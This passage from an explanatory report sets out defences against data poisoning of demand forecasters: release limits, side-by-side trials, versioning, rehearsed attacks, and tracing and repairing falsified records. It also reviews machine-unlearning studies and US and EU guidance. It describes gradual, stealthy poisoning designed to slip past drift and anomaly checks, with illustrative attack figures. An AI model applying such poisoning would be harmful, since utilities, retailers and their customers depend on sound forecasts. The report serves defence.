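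In the earlier example of four false weeks, the forecast rises by 2.5%, 3.1%, 3.8% and 4.7% in successive retrainings. A 5% limit on the change in forecast from one model to the next would let all four through. The owner should therefore also compare each new model with a fixed older model whose data someone has independently checked. A 10% limit on the change from that older model would stop the fourth model, which forecasts 114.9.

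Zanotti points out that unstable forecasts force expensive changes to supply-chain plans and reduce trust in the system, so limiting how far forecasts can move has some value even without an attacker. His study also proposes the Scaled Multi-Quantile Change, which measures change in forecasts of the likely range of demand. A retailer could use it to monitor the ranges that set safety stock, because an attacker may shift those ranges without changing the central forecast.

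### Running both models side by side

For a trial period, the current and retrained models receive the same live inputs, but only the current model's forecasts reach the schedulers. The owner compares both sets of forecasts with trusted readings as the readings arrive, and can run both sets through a copy of the scheduling program to see how the costs differ. A trial in October can't show how the retrained model performs in a heatwave, so the owner should also replay stored inputs from past heatwaves.

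Two models that agree may both be wrong. If they use yesterday's load as an input and an attacker has falsified it, their forecasts will move together. A trial is also unlikely to reveal a backdoor, so the owner still needs to search the training history with a method such as SafeTime.

The owner should decide in advance when to stop using the model. CISA recommends setting thresholds for returning to a non-AI system if performance or safety falls too low. For a load forecast, the fallback could be the load at the same hour last week, adjusted for temperature. The fallback should use substation readings from the separate system, because falsified data would make a simple forecast wrong too.

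### Keeping every version

To be able to undo a release, the owner should save each model version with its exact training table, the code that built its features, its settings, the detector thresholds and the release test results. Storage is rarely an obstacle. Three years of hourly readings from 1,000 feeders take up about 210 MB uncompressed, so weekly copies for a year come to about 11 GB. The owner should keep the copies for longer than any plausible slow attack could last, and store them where an intruder in the main database can't reach them.

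NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from security agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends an append-only, cryptographically signed database where feasible. Software checks the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, the owner should abort the run and audit the whole database for changes.

### Rehearsing an attack

An owner can test all these defences by poisoning a copy of the history. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) use a suitable test in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, although they developed it for image and text models. They poison the training data, train a model and measure the damage, then try to remove the poison and measure the damage again. In such a test, the owner still has the untouched history and can train a model on it to see what a full recovery should look like.

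The rehearsal should go through the normal data checks, retraining and release tests, and preferably the people who run them should not know which records are false. The table shows how a team at the invented utility from earlier might record two rehearsals. The utility has a peak of 1,000 MW, a reserve of 100 MW and three years of hourly data, including 180 very hot hours. All the figures are illustrative.

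| What the team records | Bulk change to stored records | Change to incoming readings on hot afternoons |
|---|---|---|
| Share altered | 10% of all records, chosen at random | 60 hours, or 0.2% of all records |
| Size of alteration | +10% | −15% |
| Detection delay | Same day, before retraining | Five weeks, after five releases |
| Shift in the peak forecast | +10 MW | −50 MW |
| Effect on the schedule if released | 10 MW of unneeded capacity | Half the reserve gone |

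The second attack changes far fewer records but does more harm, because it alters a third of the very hot hours. It also leaves no edits to stored history for the team to find. Both the delay in days and the number of poisoned releases matter, since a utility that retrains monthly might release only one or two poisoned models in the same five weeks.

The team can repeat each attack with larger alterations until some check stops it. The largest alteration that gets through, converted into megawatts or money, is a better guide to exposure than a detector's accuracy. The team also needs a run with no false data to see how often the checks would block a sound model. CISA recommends regular red teaming, in which staff or outsiders attack a system to find its weaknesses. Outsiders may be particularly useful, because the people who designed the checks will tend to try the attacks they already had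 in mind.

### Finding the date of first tampering

When someone discovers false records, the owner should pause automatic retraining and preserve copies of the data, models and logs. A simple fallback or a much older model can supply forecasts during the investigation. CISA advises operators to prepare for this by keeping a known good state to restore from and writing down how to bypass or replace the AI system.

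The date of a false record may differ from the date when someone falsified it. Suppose an intruder broke in on 20 May and changed readings from January. A model trained on 15 May used the true January readings, so it is safe to return to, even though the database now holds false ones. If the intruder instead altered readings before they reached the database, a safe model is one trained before the date of the first altered reading.

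Stored copies of the training table show when old rows changed. If readings were false on arrival, the team has to compare them with an independent source, working backwards until the two agree. It can also run every stored model on the same inputs and look for the week when the forecasts began to diverge from trusted demand. Access logs help, but an intruder may have edited them.

If it remains unclear when the poisoning began, returning to an older model is usually better. Zanotti's earlier results suggest that a retailer often loses little accuracy by doing this, though a utility with fast-changing demand might lose more. The older model also needs accurate live inputs. If it uses last week's load and that data is false, returning to it won't correct tomorrow's forecast.

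The team can look for the false records behind a suspicious forecast by first checking the training records that influence it most. In a least-squares model, the record weights described earlier show this influence directly. For more complicated models, influence functions estimate how much each record affects the forecast, and *Delta-Influence* (2024) applies them to removing poisoned data.

### Repairing or discarding records

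Discarding a false reading also means discarding every training window that contains it. With the 192-hour windows from the earlier example, false readings spaced 192 hours apart would leave no clean window, although they make up only about 0.5% of the data. Scattered false readings are therefore usually worth repairing rather than discarding. A long run of false readings is easier to discard, provided the history has other examples of the same conditions.

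Automatic repair has had mixed results. *Overcoming Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Power Grid Load Predictions* (Zhou, Canady and colleagues, 2020) simulated a local grid with 109 metered customers and used a neural network to forecast its total load an hour ahead. The attacker knew the forecasting model and the anomaly detector, and could change some meter readings by up to 20%.

The repair method uses an autoencoder, trained on data the attack hasn't altered, to find and reconstruct suspicious readings. It repeatedly leaves out a random share of the readings and reconstructs them from the rest. It does this at three levels of sensitivity and gives more weight to the level that would have predicted the previous hour best. The table shows the mean squared error with two choices of settings. Without an attack, the error was 0.126.

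| Share of meters altered | No repair | 5% of readings left out, 80 cycles | 20% of readings left out, 40 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.173 | 0.149 | 0.153 |
| 20% | 0.311 | 0.149 | 0.300 |
| 30% | 0.538 | 0.188 | 0.192 |
| 40% | 0.921 | 0.301 | 0.994 |
| 50% | 1.329 | 0.500 | 0.527 |

Repair removed most of the damage with good settings. With others, it did almost nothing when the attacker altered 20% of the meters, and it made the forecasts worse when the attacker altered 40%. An owner wouldn't know the best settings for a real attack in advance, but could test several in a rehearsal.

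This attack took place at forecast time, so the results are only indirect evidence about repairing a training history. The method also checks its forecasts against the actual load an hour later, and an attacker who falsified the history may have changed that data too. Few published tests seem to repair a poisoned load history and then measure the retrained model.

Correcting the raw records may leave false values elsewhere. Suppose the software stores a four-week average of 110 as a feature, but the corrected records average 100. The model will keep receiving 110 until the software recalculates the feature. The team should rebuild all such features, along with scaling constants, anomaly thresholds, model weights based on recent accuracy, and estimates of variability used for reserves or safety stock. It should also look for replacement values that a poisoned model supplied. The owner can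 then retrain the model and run the full release tests, using the last sound model for comparison.

### Whether machine unlearning can remove the poison

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of selected training records from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested eight methods on an image classifier and a small language model. Even when given all the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing used for the original training, none of the methods consistently matched retraining.

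In one test, 1,250 poisoned images out of 50,000 reduced an image classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Retraining without them gave 89.2%. The best unlearning method continued training on the remaining clean images and reached 86.7%, but it usually failed against targeted poisoning. Two other methods reduced the classifier to random guessing.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poisoned examples move a model further than ordinary ones, and in directions that training on clean data hardly affects. Experiments with simpler linear models supported both explanations. The second could apply to a demand forecast like the earlier holiday example, in which an attacker lowered the holiday coefficient by 300 cases. If the owner continues training only on ordinary days, the holiday column is always zero, so the training doesn't correct the coefficient.

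*MUBox* (2025) also tested unlearning on image classifiers, using known poisoned data, and found that its success varied considerably with the type and setting of the attack. One method maintained accuracy when removing 2,500 poisoned images but not when removing 5,000. Attackers may also be able to interfere with unlearning. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes poisoned data designed to slow unlearning and increase the computation it requires.

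In practice, the owner may find only some of the false records, a problem that *Corrective Machine Unlearning* defines as a separate task. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, note that even full retraining fails in this case, because the remaining poison brings the trigger back. In the holiday example, if the attacker lowered all 16 holidays and the owner deletes only ten, the other six are still 300 cases too low, and so is the next holiday forecast. Schoepf and Foster's method needs only part of the poisoned data. Unlearning with it reduced accuracy by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method.

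None of these studies tested demand forecasters, which are much cheaper to retrain than large image or language models. Based on the costs given earlier, each additional retraining would cost a retailer of Walmart's size roughly $10,000. Most owners would do better to spend their effort finding the false records and then retrain from scratch.

### What US guidance asks for

The US documents are voluntary and give no numerical limits for deciding whether to release a demand forecaster. The 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from NIST, the US standards agency, mainly defines common terms. It divides poisoning into availability, targeted, backdoor and model poisoning, which correspond closely to the attacks in earlier sections.

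The NSA calls for verification and validation each time new data enters a model, so an owner who retrains weekly would need to do both every week. The agency also suggests adding enough good data to outnumber the poisoned examples, but warns that this works only during training and can't fix a finished model.

The speed of a change in a model's performance is a poor reason to skip a comparison with trusted data. The NSA describes gradual changes as more likely to be drift and abrupt ones as more likely to be an attack. This could mislead a forecaster, because slow poisoning is designed to be gradual, and a new factory or a heatwave can change demand overnight.

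CISA asks operators to include data poisoning in their threat models and attacks on AI systems in their incident response plans. It also tells them to compare the expected number of false alarms with the number of real events. The guidance focuses on machine learning, but CISA says operators may also apply it to traditional statistical models, so a utility that forecasts with linear regression can use it.

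### Whether the EU AI Act covers a demand forecaster

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, but the Act probably does not classify most demand forecasters as high-risk.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026, amended the Act. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the regulation postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028.

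Draft guidelines from the European Commission explain which systems count as high-risk in critical infrastructure. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, lists three conditions that must all apply. The system must be a safety component, it must help manage or operate digital infrastructure, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, and its user must be an officially designated critical entity. A safety component must directly protect the infrastructure against physical harm.

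The European Commission's examples place several forecasting systems outside the high-risk group. One forecasts energy demand to optimise a grid whose core safety functions are separate, another predicts regional or local consumption, and a third forecasts grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes. The Commission accepts that errors in the imbalance forecast could affect grid stability and lead to faults in the electricity supply, but sees no direct link between the system and the harm. It says its examples aren't exhaustive and may change.

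A utility's anomaly detector could face stricter rules than its forecaster. McCann FitzGerald's list of high-risk systems includes one that detects anomalies in grid data to monitor critical functions such as load distribution or shutdown procedures. A detector that only screens training records would probably not count as high-risk, because the draft excludes tools used only for cybersecurity and tools that analyse grid data for future improvements.

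Systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A retailer's order forecast and a carrier's parcel forecast fall outside the critical infrastructure categories, so these rules would not require either company to protect its training data against poisoning.
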